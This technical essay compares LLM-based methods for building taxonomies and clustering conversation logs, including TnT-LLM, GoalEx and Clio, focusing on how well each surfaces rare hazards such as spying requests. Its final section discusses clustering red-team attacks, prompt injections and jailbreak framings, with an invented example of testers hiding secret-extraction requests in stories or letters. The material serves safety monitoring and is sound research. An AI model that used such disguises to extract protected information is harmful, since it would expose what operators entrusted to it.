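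A model with stronger reasoning then reads the summaries in batches of 200. It drafts a taxonomy from the first batch. For each later batch, it checks how well the current categories fit the new summaries, lists the problems and rewrites the taxonomy. After a set number of revisions, it checks the format and quality of the result. Each of these three steps has its own prompt, which states the intended use and the limits, including the number of categories.

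Suppose the first batch includes the fake bank message, A, and the cover letter, D, and the model drafts "Write deceptive messages" and "Edit documents". If the next batch includes the fake invoice, C, the model can widen the first category to "Create deceptive messages and documents". The spying request, F, fits neither category. The model can add a category for it, widen an existing one or ignore it, and its choice will depend partly on how many more categories the limit allows.

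In LangChain's notebook *TNT-LLM: Text Mining at Scale*, an open-source version of the method, the model revises the taxonomy by looking at the latest version and the current batch, but no earlier batches. If a single conversation in batch 3 led to a category for spying, the model can't reread that conversation when it revises the list at batch 20, and it may well merge the category into a broader one to make room.

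GPT-4 completed all ten runs for each of the two taxonomies that Wan and colleagues asked for, but GPT-3.5-Turbo completed only four for one and one for the other, mainly because it kept exceeding the maximum number of categories during revisions. The software treats an overlong list as an error and retries up to five times, even if an extra category describes something real.

### Where the analogy with gradient descent is loose

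Wan and colleagues compare phase 1 to fitting a mixture model, a relative of k-means in which each cluster has a centre, a shape and a weight. Stochastic gradient descent can fit such a model one batch at a time. It measures how badly the current parameters fit the batch, then moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

Θ_(m+1) = Θ_m − η∇L(Θ_m).

Θ_m stands for the parameters after m steps, L for the loss (the measure of bad fit), ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In the analogy, Θ is the taxonomy, with the category names corresponding to the cluster centres and the descriptions to the cluster shapes. The model's list of problems replaces the gradient, and its rewrite of the taxonomy replaces the step.

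The analogy explains why the summaries come in batches, but phase 1 lacks most of what makes gradient descent work. The model never computes a loss, so no number shows whether a revision improved the taxonomy. Wan and colleagues assume that the language model adjusts the step size η implicitly, but nothing prevents it from rewriting half the list after one unusual batch. The taxonomy also omits the weights, which would record how common each category is.

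The missing loss matters most for rare texts. In a mixture model, L is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so a text that fits no cluster well adds a large amount to the total loss. No such penalty applies when a language model revises a list of ten categories and ignores F.

Wan and colleagues have no loss function for comparing taxonomies, so they have a model compare them on a separate set of summaries and pick the one that fits best. They ran the procedure ten times and kept the best result. This reduces the risk of ending up with a bad taxonomy from a single run, but it does little to ensure that a rare hazard gets its own category. If only eight of 100,000 conversations are about spying, a batch of summaries will seldom include one of them, and a taxonomy with a category for spying will then fit the batch no better than one without.

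### Adding a level

To add a level, a team sorts the conversations into the finished categories, then repeats the drafting and revising on the conversations in each category. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025) did this with 182,330 WildChat conversations and got 28 topics and 455 subtopics, about 16 per topic.

TnT-LLM checked the labels on 100 conversations at each level with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's agreement with human annotators was 0.62 for topics and 0.61 for subtopics, slightly higher than the annotators' agreement with each other (0.58 at both levels). The finer categories were therefore about as easy to apply as the broad ones.

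Each repetition has its own limit on the number of categories, so a request too rare to become one of 28 topics might still become one of 16 subtopics. But the 455 subtopics averaged about 400 conversations each, and some were much larger. "Programming" and "Fan-fiction and Crossover" contained so many conversations that Zhang and colleagues then grouped the keywords within them.

### Phase 2: training a cheap classifier

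In phase 2, a large model labels only a sample of the conversations, because labelling all of them would be slow and expensive. It chooses one primary category for each conversation and lists any others that apply. A small classifier then learns to predict those labels from the conversations' embeddings and labels the rest. According to LangChain's notebook, computing embeddings costs roughly a hundredth as much as labelling with a language model.

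Since the small classifier learns only from the large model's labels, it tends to copy that model's mistakes, and it can't add a category.

### The Bing experiment excluded harmful conversations

Wan and colleagues tested the method on Bing Copilot conversations from August to October 2023. They sampled 1,000 a week for ten weeks to write and test the taxonomies (phase 1), and another 5,000 a week for the classifiers (phase 2). Before using the samples, they deleted personal information from the text and removed every conversation with "harmful or inappropriate content". This left 9,592 of the 10,000 conversations for phase 1 and 48,160 of the 50,000 for phase 2, a loss of about 4% from each.

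TnT-LLM therefore could not write a category for fraud, weapons or self-harm, and none of the 35 categories in the published taxonomies describes a harmful use. The experiment shows how well the method sorts ordinary conversations, but provides almost no evidence about how well it finds harmful ones.

A safety team could leave out the content filter, but the published results might not hold without it. Anthropic found that Claude's evasiveness about harmful text made Clio less accurate, and a model that writes 20-word summaries could be evasive in the same way.

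The filter also removed only what it detected as harmful, so it could have missed a hazard that nobody had listed. A politely worded request like F may have been among the 9,592 conversations, but the taxonomies don't reveal one. The closest categories are "General Solution and Advice Seeking" and "Personal Counseling and Emotional Support".

### Embeddings matched on topic but not on intent

The experiment produced two taxonomies of the same conversations, one with 10 categories of user intent, such as "Planning and Scheduling", and one with 25 domains, or topics, such as "Food and Nutrition". For the baseline, Wan and colleagues embedded the conversations, split them into 10 or 25 clusters with k-means, and had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo name each cluster from summaries of 200 of its conversations.

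Three of the paper's authors rated the results on 200 English conversations without knowing which method had produced each category. To measure accuracy, they chose whether a conversation's assigned category or another picked at random from the same taxonomy fitted it better. They also judged whether the assigned category was relevant to the stated use. "History and Culture", for example, would fail as an intent because it is a topic.

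TnT-LLM with GPT-4 did best in most of these comparisons. Some of the k-means clusters that GPT-4 had named were about as accurate on topics as TnT-LLM with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the clusters did badly on intent. Wan and colleagues suggest that embeddings easily capture a conversation's topic, while working out the user's intent takes more reasoning and an understanding of the instructions.

This difference matters for safety because many hazards lie in what the user intends. "How do I find out where someone lives?" could come from a person returning a lost wallet or from a stalker, and both conversations would be about finding an address.

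The raters agreed only moderately, as the kappas below show.

| Judgement | Human raters with each other | GPT-4 with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intent | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, topic | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Relevance, intent | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Relevance, topic | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Wan and colleagues take GPT-4's higher figures as a sign that it can be a reliable rater. They used it to repeat the accuracy test on about 2,000 conversations in many languages and got similar results. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4's reliability, because the majority view of three people varies less than any one person's and is therefore easier to agree with. GPT-4 had also written some of the categories it was judging.

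The accuracy test is also easy, because the alternative to the assigned category is chosen at random. For a question about pizza, the choice might be between "Food and Nutrition" and "Legal and Regulatory Information". With 25 categories, the alternative is the most similar category only about once in 24 times, so two overlapping categories could both score well.

The result also does not show that Clio would fail on intent. The baseline embedded the conversations and summarised them only after clustering, whereas Clio embeds the answer to a question about what the user requested. The baseline also had to produce 10 or 25 clusters directly, but Clio can start with thousands and have Claude combine them.

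In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) later compared TnT-LLM with CLIMB, a method closer to Clio. CLIMB clusters embeddings, has language models write categories for each cluster, and then builds broader categories above them. The researchers ran both methods with five language models on data from seven software-engineering papers whose authors had written taxonomies by hand.

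Language models rated TnT-LLM's taxonomies about as highly as the human ones. CLIMB's did as well where the categories matched the wording of the texts, but worse where the categories depended on something the texts didn't state, a pattern similar to that for topic and intent. Tests of GoalEx, which also works from a stated goal, suggest the same. TnT-LLM cost 8 to 49 times as much as CLIMB, took 15 to 40 times as long, and tended to produce overly complex taxonomies.

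Results on research papers are less clear. *SC-Taxo* (2026) uses normalised mutual information to measure how closely several methods' taxonomies match reference taxonomies. TnT-LLM scored 0.52, above two methods that cluster embeddings (0.45 and 0.50) but below CAM-Taxo (0.60), in which a language model guides the clustering by several aspects of each paper. The Bing baseline may therefore have done poorly because of what it clustered, rather than because it used clustering.

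### How the small classifiers did

To test phase 2, four of the paper's authors labelled 400 English conversations by hand, with three people labelling each one. GPT-4 chose the same primary intent as the human consensus in 65.5% of cases, and a logistic regression (one of the simplest classifiers) trained on GPT-4's labels did so in 65.8%. The difference is about one conversation, so the classifier did as well as GPT-4. On topics, GPT-4 matched the consensus in 63.8% of cases and the classifier in 64.0%.

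The intent result also helps explain why k-means had failed. The logistic regression used only embeddings, from the same embedding model as one of the baselines, so the embeddings contained information about intent. K-means groups texts by overall distance, which probably depends mostly on topic, whereas the classifier could learn from labelled examples which combinations of numbers in an embedding indicate intent. A safety team could train a similar classifier for hazards it already has examples of.

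Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on small categories. On macro-averaged F1, which gives every category equal weight, the logistic regression scored 0.57 on topics, GPT-4 scored 0.60, and a classifier built from decision trees scored 0.48. These scores are rough because the 400 conversations were spread over 25 topics, but lightweight classifiers seem to lose the most accuracy on rare categories.

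The choice of embedding model made a large difference in languages other than English. On about 10,000 conversations, the logistic regression matched GPT-4's intent labels 76% of the time in English and 73% in other languages. With a different embedding model, it matched them 75% of the time in English and 62% in other languages.

Agreement was much weaker when the annotators and GPT-4 had to list every category that applied. The kappa between GPT-4 and the human consensus fell to 0.27 for intents and 0.10 for topics, while the kappa among the humans was 0.42 and 0.47. The test is strict because two lists count as agreeing only if they are identical. GPT-4 listed more categories than the humans did. It found 75% of the topics they had chosen, but they had chosen only 44% of the topics it listed.

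Extra labels would distort a count of how common each topic is, but they could help a safety team. If a conversation covers both a cover letter and a partner's messages, Clio puts it in a single cluster, while TnT-LLM can label it with both subjects. An analyst who opens the category for partners' messages would then find that conversation, along with many that don't belong there.

### What a tiny "Other" can conceal

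In the Bing experiment, coverage was above 99.5% for both taxonomies, so fewer than ten of the roughly 1,900 test conversations ended up in "Other".

Coverage measures only how often the model accepts one of the categories, so a taxonomy can score highly and still miss a lot. Broad categories fit nearly everything, and a taxonomy with the single category "User asks for something" would also score close to 100%. "General Solution and Advice Seeking" covers any request for non-technical advice or instructions, which includes F, so assigning F to it counts as a success even though the label doesn't indicate spying.

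The fixed number of categories makes such labels hard to avoid. Twenty-five categories have to average 4% of the conversations each, or 4,000 in a collection of 100,000. A category for eight spying requests would take the place of one that could cover thousands of conversations, and the method gives the model no reason to choose the smaller category. Ten intents have to be broader still. A team could raise the limit, since Wan and colleagues found that a sample of about 10,000 conversations was enough for a good taxonomy of up to 100 categories.

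A small remainder has the advantage that people can read all of it. At 0.5%, 100,000 conversations would leave at most 500, which would take about a day to read at one a minute. How useful that reading is depends on how conversations end up in the remainder. LangChain's notebook files a conversation under "Other" whenever the model's label doesn't exactly match a category name, so its remainder can include conversations with misspelled labels as well as unusual requests. A team looking for hazards could instead tell the model to choose "Other" unless a category describes the request specifically, which would lower coverage but make the remainder more useful.

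However, the small classifier might not keep the "Other" conversations separate. If 0.5% of its roughly 29,000 training conversations were labelled "Other", it would have about 145 examples with nothing in common except that they fit no other category. It would probably learn little from them and put most unusual requests in ordinary categories.

Researchers who use TnT-LLM disagree about what to do with items that fit no category. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) adapted phase 1 to list the therapeutic techniques used in conversations. One of its 12 final categories was "none of the above", which it left out as "not testable". This makes sense in a study of known techniques, but in a search for hazards it would discard the conversations most worth reading. Nakashima and colleagues kept "Other" as an ordinary category and chose not to report coverage. Their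 data contained irrelevant items that can correctly be labeled "Other", so higher coverage wouldn't necessarily have meant a better taxonomy.

The mental-health study also changed how phase 1 draws its batches. It grouped its 37,453 short phrases describing techniques into clusters and took some from each cluster in turn, rather than drawing 200 phrases at random for each batch. Phrases from small clusters therefore appear far more often than they would in a random draw. This could help with rare hazards, but only if the clustering has already separated them from everything else, so this version of TnT-LLM shares some of Clio's weakness.

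### A borrowed taxonomy for M365 Copilot

Microsoft has since combined TnT-LLM with its product managers' knowledge. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people use M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that comes with Microsoft's office software. They ran phase 1 on WildChat, a set of conversations with a general chatbot, then merged the resulting intents with the managers' categories to keep the taxonomy relevant to office work. The merged taxonomy includes "Meeting Management", which seems more likely to have come from the managers than from WildChat.

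The taxonomy has two levels. GPT-4.1-mini assigned each user prompt first to a broad intent and then to a narrower one within it, so the study did not use the small classifier from phase 2. The study covered 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, each from a different conversation and with three other prompts for context. Requests for information and requests to improve existing text made up almost 60% of the total.

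A fixed taxonomy makes it possible to follow changes over time, which is difficult with Clio because its clusters differ from run to run. In a separate sample of 5.3 million prompts from June to September 2025, the share of requests for information fell from 38% to 33%, and the share of requests to improve text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. But a new kind of use has no category of its own, so it is counted in an existing category or in the remainder.

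About 8% of the prompts, or some 14,000, were "ambiguous/other", a much larger remainder than in the Bing experiment. Some were probably just unclear, since the model was classifying single prompts and not whole conversations. Microsoft's staff couldn't check, because the analysis ran in a secure environment where nobody could read the prompts. But a language model can read them, so Microsoft could run phase 1 again on those 14,000 alone. Any hazard among them would be more likely to get its own category, because there would be far fewer other topics. Microsoft could publish the hazard's share only if it included at least five users from five customer organisations, as its privacy rule required for every published total.

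## GoalEx: clustering by a stated goal

A company could group the same customer reviews by product, by complaint or by mood, but k-means has no setting for choosing among them. GoalEx, which came out a year before TnT-LLM, lets the user choose. The user supplies a collection of texts, a number K, and a goal in plain words, such as "I want to cluster the texts based on their emotions". GoalEx returns K clusters, each with a description.

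Wang and colleagues require each description to be a statement that is either true or false of a single text, such as "conveys happiness". A cluster consists of the texts for which a language model judged the description true. Clio forms each cluster before naming it, and the name only has to fit most of the cluster. In GoalEx, a text ends up under a description that doesn't fit it only if the model misjudges that text, and a reader can check the judgement by comparing the text with the description.

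### Propose, assign, select

In the first stage, a language model reads a random sample of the texts, followed by the goal, and proposes eight candidate descriptions. The sample usually fills at most three quarters of the model's context window. GoalEx repeats this step with different samples until it has about 30 to 50 candidates.

In the second stage, another model reads one candidate description and one text at a time and answers whether the description is true of the text. The prompt ends with "When uncertain, output No", so borderline texts tend to be left out of the cluster. The answers form an assignment matrix A, with a row for each text and a column for each of the J candidates. A_xj is 1 if candidate j describes text x, and 0 otherwise.

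The third stage selects K candidates. Let s_j be 1 if GoalEx selects candidate j and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint is

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_J = K,

and the number of selected descriptions that are true of text x is

m_x = A_x1 s_1 + A_x2 s_2 + … + A_xJ s_J.

Ideally, m_x is 1 for every text. A text adds 1 to the loss if no selected description fits it, 0 if exactly one does, and λ(m_x − 1) if several do, so λ is the penalty for each extra membership. GoalEx searches for the selection with the lowest total loss.

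There are about 5.9 million ways to choose 8 descriptions out of 30, and over 500 million ways to choose 8 out of 50. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem as an integer linear program, in which the total and all the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. The loss itself isn't linear, because it falls until m_x reaches 1 and then rises. To get round this, they give each text an extra variable a_x and require

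a_x ≥ 1 − m_x and a_x ≥ λ(m_x − 1).

Minimising the sum of these variables lowers each a_x to the larger of its two bounds, which equals the loss for that text. Such problems can be very slow to solve in theory, but the researchers found that existing software reaches reasonable solutions efficiently.

### Five texts and four descriptions

The paper illustrates the method with five short texts about people's feelings and four candidate descriptions.

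| Text | (i) Happiness | (ii) Boredom | (iii) Sadness | (iv) Strong emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Nothing interesting happened | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b. Peace of mind after yoga | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c. Heartbroken and unable to sleep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d. Mildly gloomy on a rainy day | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e. A girlfriend agreed to marry the writer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With K = 3, selecting (i), (ii) and (iii) gives every text exactly one description, so the loss is 0. Selecting (i), (iii) and (iv) leaves text a without a description, which adds 1 to the loss. It also gives c and e two descriptions each, which adds λ for each text. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 2. The other two selections each leave one text without a description and give another text two, for a loss of 1.5.

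"Conveys a strong emotion" is true of both texts assigned to it, but it is not selected because it overlaps with the candidates about happiness and sadness. A description of a hazard could be rejected for the same reason. "Tries to deceive someone" fits both the fake invoice and the request to read a girlfriend's messages unnoticed, but selecting it creates overlaps if the other candidates are about business documents and relationships. A safety team could reduce this problem by lowering λ, or by stating a goal such as "cluster these requests by the harm they could cause", so that the candidates describe harms instead of subjects.

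GoalEx repeats the procedure five times. After the first round, it gives the proposing model texts that no description has covered yet. An unusual text is therefore more likely to lead to a new description than it would be with random sampling, although the final answer can still include only K descriptions.

### Results on collections with known categories

Wang and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo to propose descriptions and Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model from Google, to check them. Both are far behind current models. They gave each method the correct number of clusters and used the macro-averaged F1 score to measure how well it recovered the known categories.

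Two of the three baselines ran k-means on embeddings, one using E5 and the other Instructor. Instructor accepts an instruction along with each text, so the researchers could give it the goal too. The third baseline was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model based on word counts.

| Collection and goal | GoalEx | Instructor | E5 | LDA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, topic | 87 | 84 | 86 | 53 | 27 |
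| DBpedia, topic | 71 | 82 | 72 | 51 | 11 |
| *New York Times*, topic | 70 | 69 | 67 | 51 | 14 |
| Synthetic texts, topic | 98 | 77 | 96 | 28 | 27 |
| *New York Times*, location | 76 | 54 | 55 | 40 | 13 |
| Synthetic texts, language | 97 | 25 | 27 | 83 | 27 |
| Synthetic texts, style | 31 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 27 |

GoalEx clustered by topic about as well as the embeddings did, except on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia articles in 14 categories. In the run that Wang and colleagues examined, GoalEx had combined animals and plants under "biology". The animal category was therefore matched with a cluster about lakes and got an F1 score of 3. If it had scored 80, the average would have been about 5.5 points higher, which is half of GoalEx's deficit. The researchers consider the mistake benign, and it is for a reader who wants an overview. Merging "phishing" with "marketing emails" would matter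 more to a safety team.

The last three rows show the advantage of a stated goal. Claude wrote the 1,024 synthetic texts to cover every combination of four topics, four styles and four languages, so grouping them by topic does not help group them by language. Instructor scored no better than chance on language, even when instructed to cluster by language. Wang and colleagues conclude that it has a built-in tendency to cluster by topic, which fits the k-means baseline's poor results on user intent in the TnT-LLM experiment.

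The language task is easier than the gap between 97 and 25 suggests. LDA scored 83 without knowing the goal, since texts in French and German share few words. The location result is better evidence for GoalEx, because no other method scored above 55.

Every method had difficulty clustering by style. GoalEx's score rose from 31 to 45 when GPT-4 proposed the descriptions and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked them, and Wang and colleagues expected better models to raise it further. Safety teams have reason to care about style, because how a request is made can matter as much as its subject, as with the courteous phishing email.

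The researchers also ran GoalEx on 12 collections with open-ended goals, such as sorting customer reviews or the reasons annotators disliked a summary. Human raters correctly matched texts with GoalEx's descriptions 80% of the time, compared with 71% for Instructor's clusters and 56% for LDA's.

These tests provide little evidence about rare categories. When Wang and colleagues made the categories in DBpedia uneven in size or added texts that didn't belong, GoalEx was not much more vulnerable than k-means on Instructor's embeddings. But that is a low standard for finding eight texts among 100,000, and the researchers list small clusters as an open problem.

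### Building a hierarchy by repetition

GoalEx builds a hierarchy by running again on each cluster of more than 20 texts. The code that Wang, Shang and Zhong released creates two levels by default, with eight clusters at each split, so a full hierarchy has 8 broad categories and 64 narrower ones. The researchers built hierarchies of debate arguments, model errors and customer reviews this way.

The results contained repeated categories and categories unrelated to the goal. The repetition occurs because the loss penalises overlap only among descriptions selected together, so GoalEx can select "complains about delivery" under both "dislikes the product" and "dislikes the seller".

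The minimum of 20 texts does little harm in a search for hazards, since a person can read 20 conversations in 20 minutes. The texts that drop out are a larger concern. A text that fits none of the top descriptions never reaches the second level, and each further split can leave out more. If two-thirds of the texts fit a category at each level, only about 44% would have one at the second level.

### The texts that no description fits

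For the benchmark scores above, Wang and colleagues forced every text into a cluster. When they didn't, the descriptions GoalEx selected covered only 66% of the texts, leaving a remainder of 34%. Exactly one description applied to 60% of the texts.

This coverage is low compared with the 100% that k-means guarantees or the 99.5% in TnT-LLM's Bing experiment. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving a text out is better than putting it in a cluster whose description doesn't fit it. The argument is especially strong for hazards, because a new hazard is more likely to be among the texts that no current category explains than in a random sample.

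However, a remainder of 34% is too large to read. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would contain 34,000, and one person reading one a minute would need about 14 weeks. Many of these conversations would be ordinary, because the checking model answers "No" whenever it is uncertain and K descriptions can't cover everything.

Some of the leftover texts already have a fitting description that GoalEx generated and then discarded. In checks of the separate stages, coverage fell from 80% to 62% in one case and from 86% to 69% in another when GoalEx narrowed the candidates to K. A safety team should therefore read all 30 to 50 candidates, which takes a few minutes, before opening the leftover texts. The assignment matrix also shows which texts each discarded candidate described, so the team can concentrate on texts that no candidate fits.

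### Using embeddings to choose what to test

GoalEx checks hopeless descriptions as thoroughly as good ones. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings to find more promising candidates. Ruiqi Zhong also co-wrote the GoalEx paper.

For each cluster, their system first finds a direction in the embedding space that matches a group of texts. It then sorts a sample of texts by how well they match that direction, and a language model proposes descriptions that would explain the order. The system keeps the five descriptions that best fit the order and selects the one that most improves the clustering. It repeatedly replaces the least useful description in the same way.

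The method's average F1 score over five collections was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for GoalEx and 0.56 for a version that chose among the model's proposals at random. K-means on embeddings scored 0.65 but produced no descriptions. GoalEx scored higher than the method on DBpedia, with 0.75 against 0.68.

The change to the loss is more interesting for a search for hazards. If n texts fit a description, each text assigned to that cluster adds log n to the loss. A text that fits no description goes into a "background cluster" and adds log N, where N is the size of the collection. A description that is true of every text, such as "asks for something", therefore doesn't reduce the loss, whereas under GoalEx's loss it would count as complete coverage.

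Small categories also do somewhat better under the newer loss. Suppose a collection of 100,000 texts has two candidate categories, one with 4,000 texts and one with eight, and no other category covers either group. Selecting the larger category reduces GoalEx's loss 500 times as much as selecting the smaller one. It reduces the newer loss about 170 times as much, so the smaller category still has little chance of being selected.

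Zhong and colleagues applied the method to users' opening messages in WildChat. One aim was to let developers "ban unforeseen harmful applications", but the category they highlight, "requesting graphic design prompts", is harmless. As in GoalEx's hierarchies, some categories overlapped heavily and some subcategories didn't belong under their parents.

The run was also small. It tested around 100 descriptions on 1,024 messages, which took roughly 100,000 calls to a language model. If eight of 100,000 messages concern a new hazard, a random sample of 1,024 has an 8% chance of including any of them.

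### Cheaper ways to check every text

GoalEx needs three million answers per round to check 30 candidates against 100,000 conversations, and it runs for up to five rounds. If each answer cost as much as one of Clio's summaries, a round would cost $1,350, compared with $45 for summarizing all 100,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues warn users of their code that it is expensive and recommend running it on a sample, which is reasonable for common categories but usually removes the rare ones.

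Database researchers have been trying to reduce the same cost in "semantic filters", which return the documents that fit a description. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) explains the usual method, a proxy cascade, in which a cheap model scores every document and an expensive model reads only the uncertain ones. *Falcon* (Liu and Lan, 2026) reduced running time and token cost by a factor of up to 7.3 compared with existing methods on six datasets.

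Liu and Lan point out that earlier cascades waste the expensive model's answers when very few documents match. A cascade usually learns from a small sample labelled by the expensive model, and if only eight documents in 100,000 match, the sample will probably contain none of them. Falcon also uses a language model's prior knowledge of the description, which could help with a rare hazard if somebody has described it.

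Clustering can reduce the number of calls much further. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups the documents with k-means, has the language model check a sample from each cluster, and uses a vote among those answers to decide the rest. If the vote is too close, the system splits the cluster and tries again. This took between 1.28 and 355 times fewer calls than earlier methods, with similar accuracy. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim and Catheland, 2026) also starts with clustering, but trains a lightweight proxy when clustering no longer decides enough documents.

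Voting is risky for rare texts. As with Clio's naming step, a sample of 50 from a cluster of 1,000 conversations will probably miss all eight spying requests, and the vote then rejects all eight. If the sample includes one, the system keeps it, but a vote of 49 to one could still reject the other seven.

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) describes a different approach, in which a small model is trained to answer thousands of yes-or-no questions about a text in a single pass. Generating the training answers with GPT-4o-mini cost $31, whereas having GPT-4o-mini answer everything would have cost $244,551. The small model's answers matched GPT-4o-mini's 96% of the time. But that average doesn't measure how well the small model detects rare hazards, because a model that always answered "no" would be right 99.99% of the time on a question whose answer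 is "yes" for eight texts in 100,000.

Thousands of answers are also hard for a person to read. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the questions in four levels, from 213 broad ones to 13,914 specific ones, and links each specific question to a broader one that it implies. A reader can then see that a text concerns insects without reading the questions about particular kinds of fly. The broad questions come from samples of the texts, whereas Claude builds Clio's upper levels only from the names below them. But the system writes all its questions from k-means clusters, so it may have no question about a hazard scattered across many clusters.

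*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cluster texts by a goal without asking questions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, many of which correspond to concepts that people recognise. Llama 3.3 70B reads each text once, and the autoencoder identifies which of 61,521 described features are present. The researchers then cluster the texts using only the features whose descriptions resemble the goal.

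Given the goal "step by step reasoning", this method grouped 1,000 solutions to math problems by how they explained the steps, whereas Instructor, given a similar instruction, grouped them by subject, such as time or money. The method therefore shares GoalEx's main advantage, which is clustering by a stated goal. Its features can also be reused for a new goal without reading the texts again.

The autoencoder has 65,536 features, and about 4,000 of them lack descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because its developer, Goodfire, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". A safety team looking for hazards would need a version that still had those features.

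The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to put all the descriptions into one prompt and ask which fits best, so that 100,000 conversations need 100,000 calls instead of three million. *ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this after a language model has written exactly K topics with definitions, so it doesn't need GoalEx's selection stage.

Their tests suggest that assigning texts to topics is now easier than finding the topics. GPT-4o put 89% of questions from bank customers under the right topic when the researchers supplied the correct topics, but only 68% when it had to find them itself. On a collection of tweets, placing similar tweets near each other in the prompt raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

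ClusterFusion can sample equally from k-means groups so that small ones are included, as the mental-health study that adapted TnT-LLM did. But four of the five test collections were small enough for the model to read in full, so the results provide little evidence of how well the sampling works.

ClusterFusion also doesn't allow a remainder of texts that fit no topic. The model has to choose a topic from the list, and if it answers with anything else, the system prompts it again. Xu and colleagues removed the "out-of-scope" questions from one of their collections before testing, so their scores leave out the texts for which GoalEx's "No" would have been most useful.

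## Clustering red-team attacks

GoalEx lets a user choose whether to group texts by subject, mood or style. That choice is hard to avoid with red-team attacks, because each attack combines a harmful request with a way of phrasing it. A tester can put the same request as a plain question, as part of a story or as a form to fill in. A safety team looking for unlisted hazards wants all three in one group. A team repairing a model's defences may prefer to group all the stories together, whatever harm they involve.

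In ordinary traffic, a rare hazard might be eight harmful requests among cover letters and history quizzes. In a collection of attacks, nearly every text asks for something harmful, so an unlisted hazard has to be distinguished from the listed ones. Cluster size is also less informative. The spam network that Clio found was suspicious because of its volume, but the number of attacks of one kind mostly reflects what the testers happened to try.

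### Two secrets and two disguises

Suppose a publisher tells its chatbot to keep two secrets, the ending of a detective novel and the recipe for a plum pudding. Testers try two ways of getting each secret. These four attacks and their positions are invented.

| | What the tester wants | Manner of asking | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The novel's ending | Inside a pirate story | (0, 0) |
| Q | The pudding recipe | Inside a pirate story | (2, 0) |
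| R | The novel's ending | In a formal letter | (0, 4) |
| S | The pudding recipe | In a formal letter | (2, 4) |

The positions are chosen so that the manner affects the embedding twice as much as the request does, which is plausible if the pirate story runs to 300 words and the request to ten. With k = 2, grouping by manner gives a total squared distance of 4, and grouping by secret gives 16. K-means can stop at either grouping, but keeping the lowest total from several runs selects the grouping by manner. One cluster then contains the pirate stories and the other contains the letters, with both secrets in each.

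If attackers used 50 manners of attack instead of two, attacks on the novel's ending could fall into 50 different clusters. Eight attacks that seek a new hazard, each in a different manner, could fall into eight different clusters, and no cluster's name would mention the hazard.

If a language model first summarises what each tester wants, P and R both become "Find out how the novel ends". The disguise no longer affects their positions, so k-means groups the attacks by secret. If the model instead summarises how each tester asks, P and Q both become "Ask inside a pirate story". A team that clusters both kinds of summary gets two labels for each attack and can count how often each secret occurs in each disguise.

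This depends on the summariser recognising the tester's real aim. The tester wrote the attack to mislead a language model, and the summariser is also a language model, so it may report that the user wants a pirate story. It may also describe the harm vaguely, as Claude did with some of the concerning conversations in Clio's tests. If an attack succeeded, the chatbot's reply can help, because a reply that reveals the novel's ending shows what the tester wanted.

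### What embeddings of attacks respond to

The best evidence on real attacks only partly supports the example's assumption that manner dominates. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studies prompt injections, which are texts that an attacker writes to override the instructions a model has received from an application or its user. It argues that an ordinary embedding model places a text by its meaning, including its topic and what it requests, which may not match how the attacker constructed it.

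To test this, they embedded 4,663 attack templates with the specific request removed, sorted them into 33 clusters with k-means, and compared the clusters with labels describing how each attack is built. The adjusted Rand index, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means a perfect match, was 0.137. It rose to 0.387 when they instructed the embedding model to represent how an attack is built.

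So even without the requests, ordinary embeddings grouped these attacks only weakly by how they were constructed. One possible reason is that a disguise has its own subject. A pirate story is about ships and treasure, so an embedding model may place it near a formal letter about ships. Raw attacks could then cluster by the subject of the disguise rather than by their harm or construction. For someone looking for hazards, this would be no better than clustering by construction, since attacks aimed at the same harm would still be scattered.

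The instruction had more effect here than it did with Instructor in the GoalEx experiments. But k-means puts each attack in only one cluster, whatever the instruction, and Damianakis and Psounis found that attacks usually combine several techniques.

*MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, puts each of 272 harmful requests into six framings, for 1,632 combinations. Because every request appears in every framing, a researcher could directly test whether embeddings mainly reflect the request or the framing. They would cluster the embeddings, compute the adjusted Rand index once against the requests and once against the framings, and see which score is higher.

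### Anthropic's map of 38,961 attacks

An early map of attacks, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), grouped them largely by harm, although it used the raw transcripts. The paper describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Most were conversations of one to four turns in which the worker tried to make an assistant say harmful things.

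The researchers embedded each transcript by averaging the internal activity of one layer of a language model over all the transcript's tokens. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, the algorithm behind Clio's map, and coloured each attack by how successful the worker thought it had been. Then they read attacks, drew ellipses around groups that seemed to share a theme, and labelled the groups by hand. Because they chose the groups themselves, the method had no preset number of clusters and no minimum cluster size.

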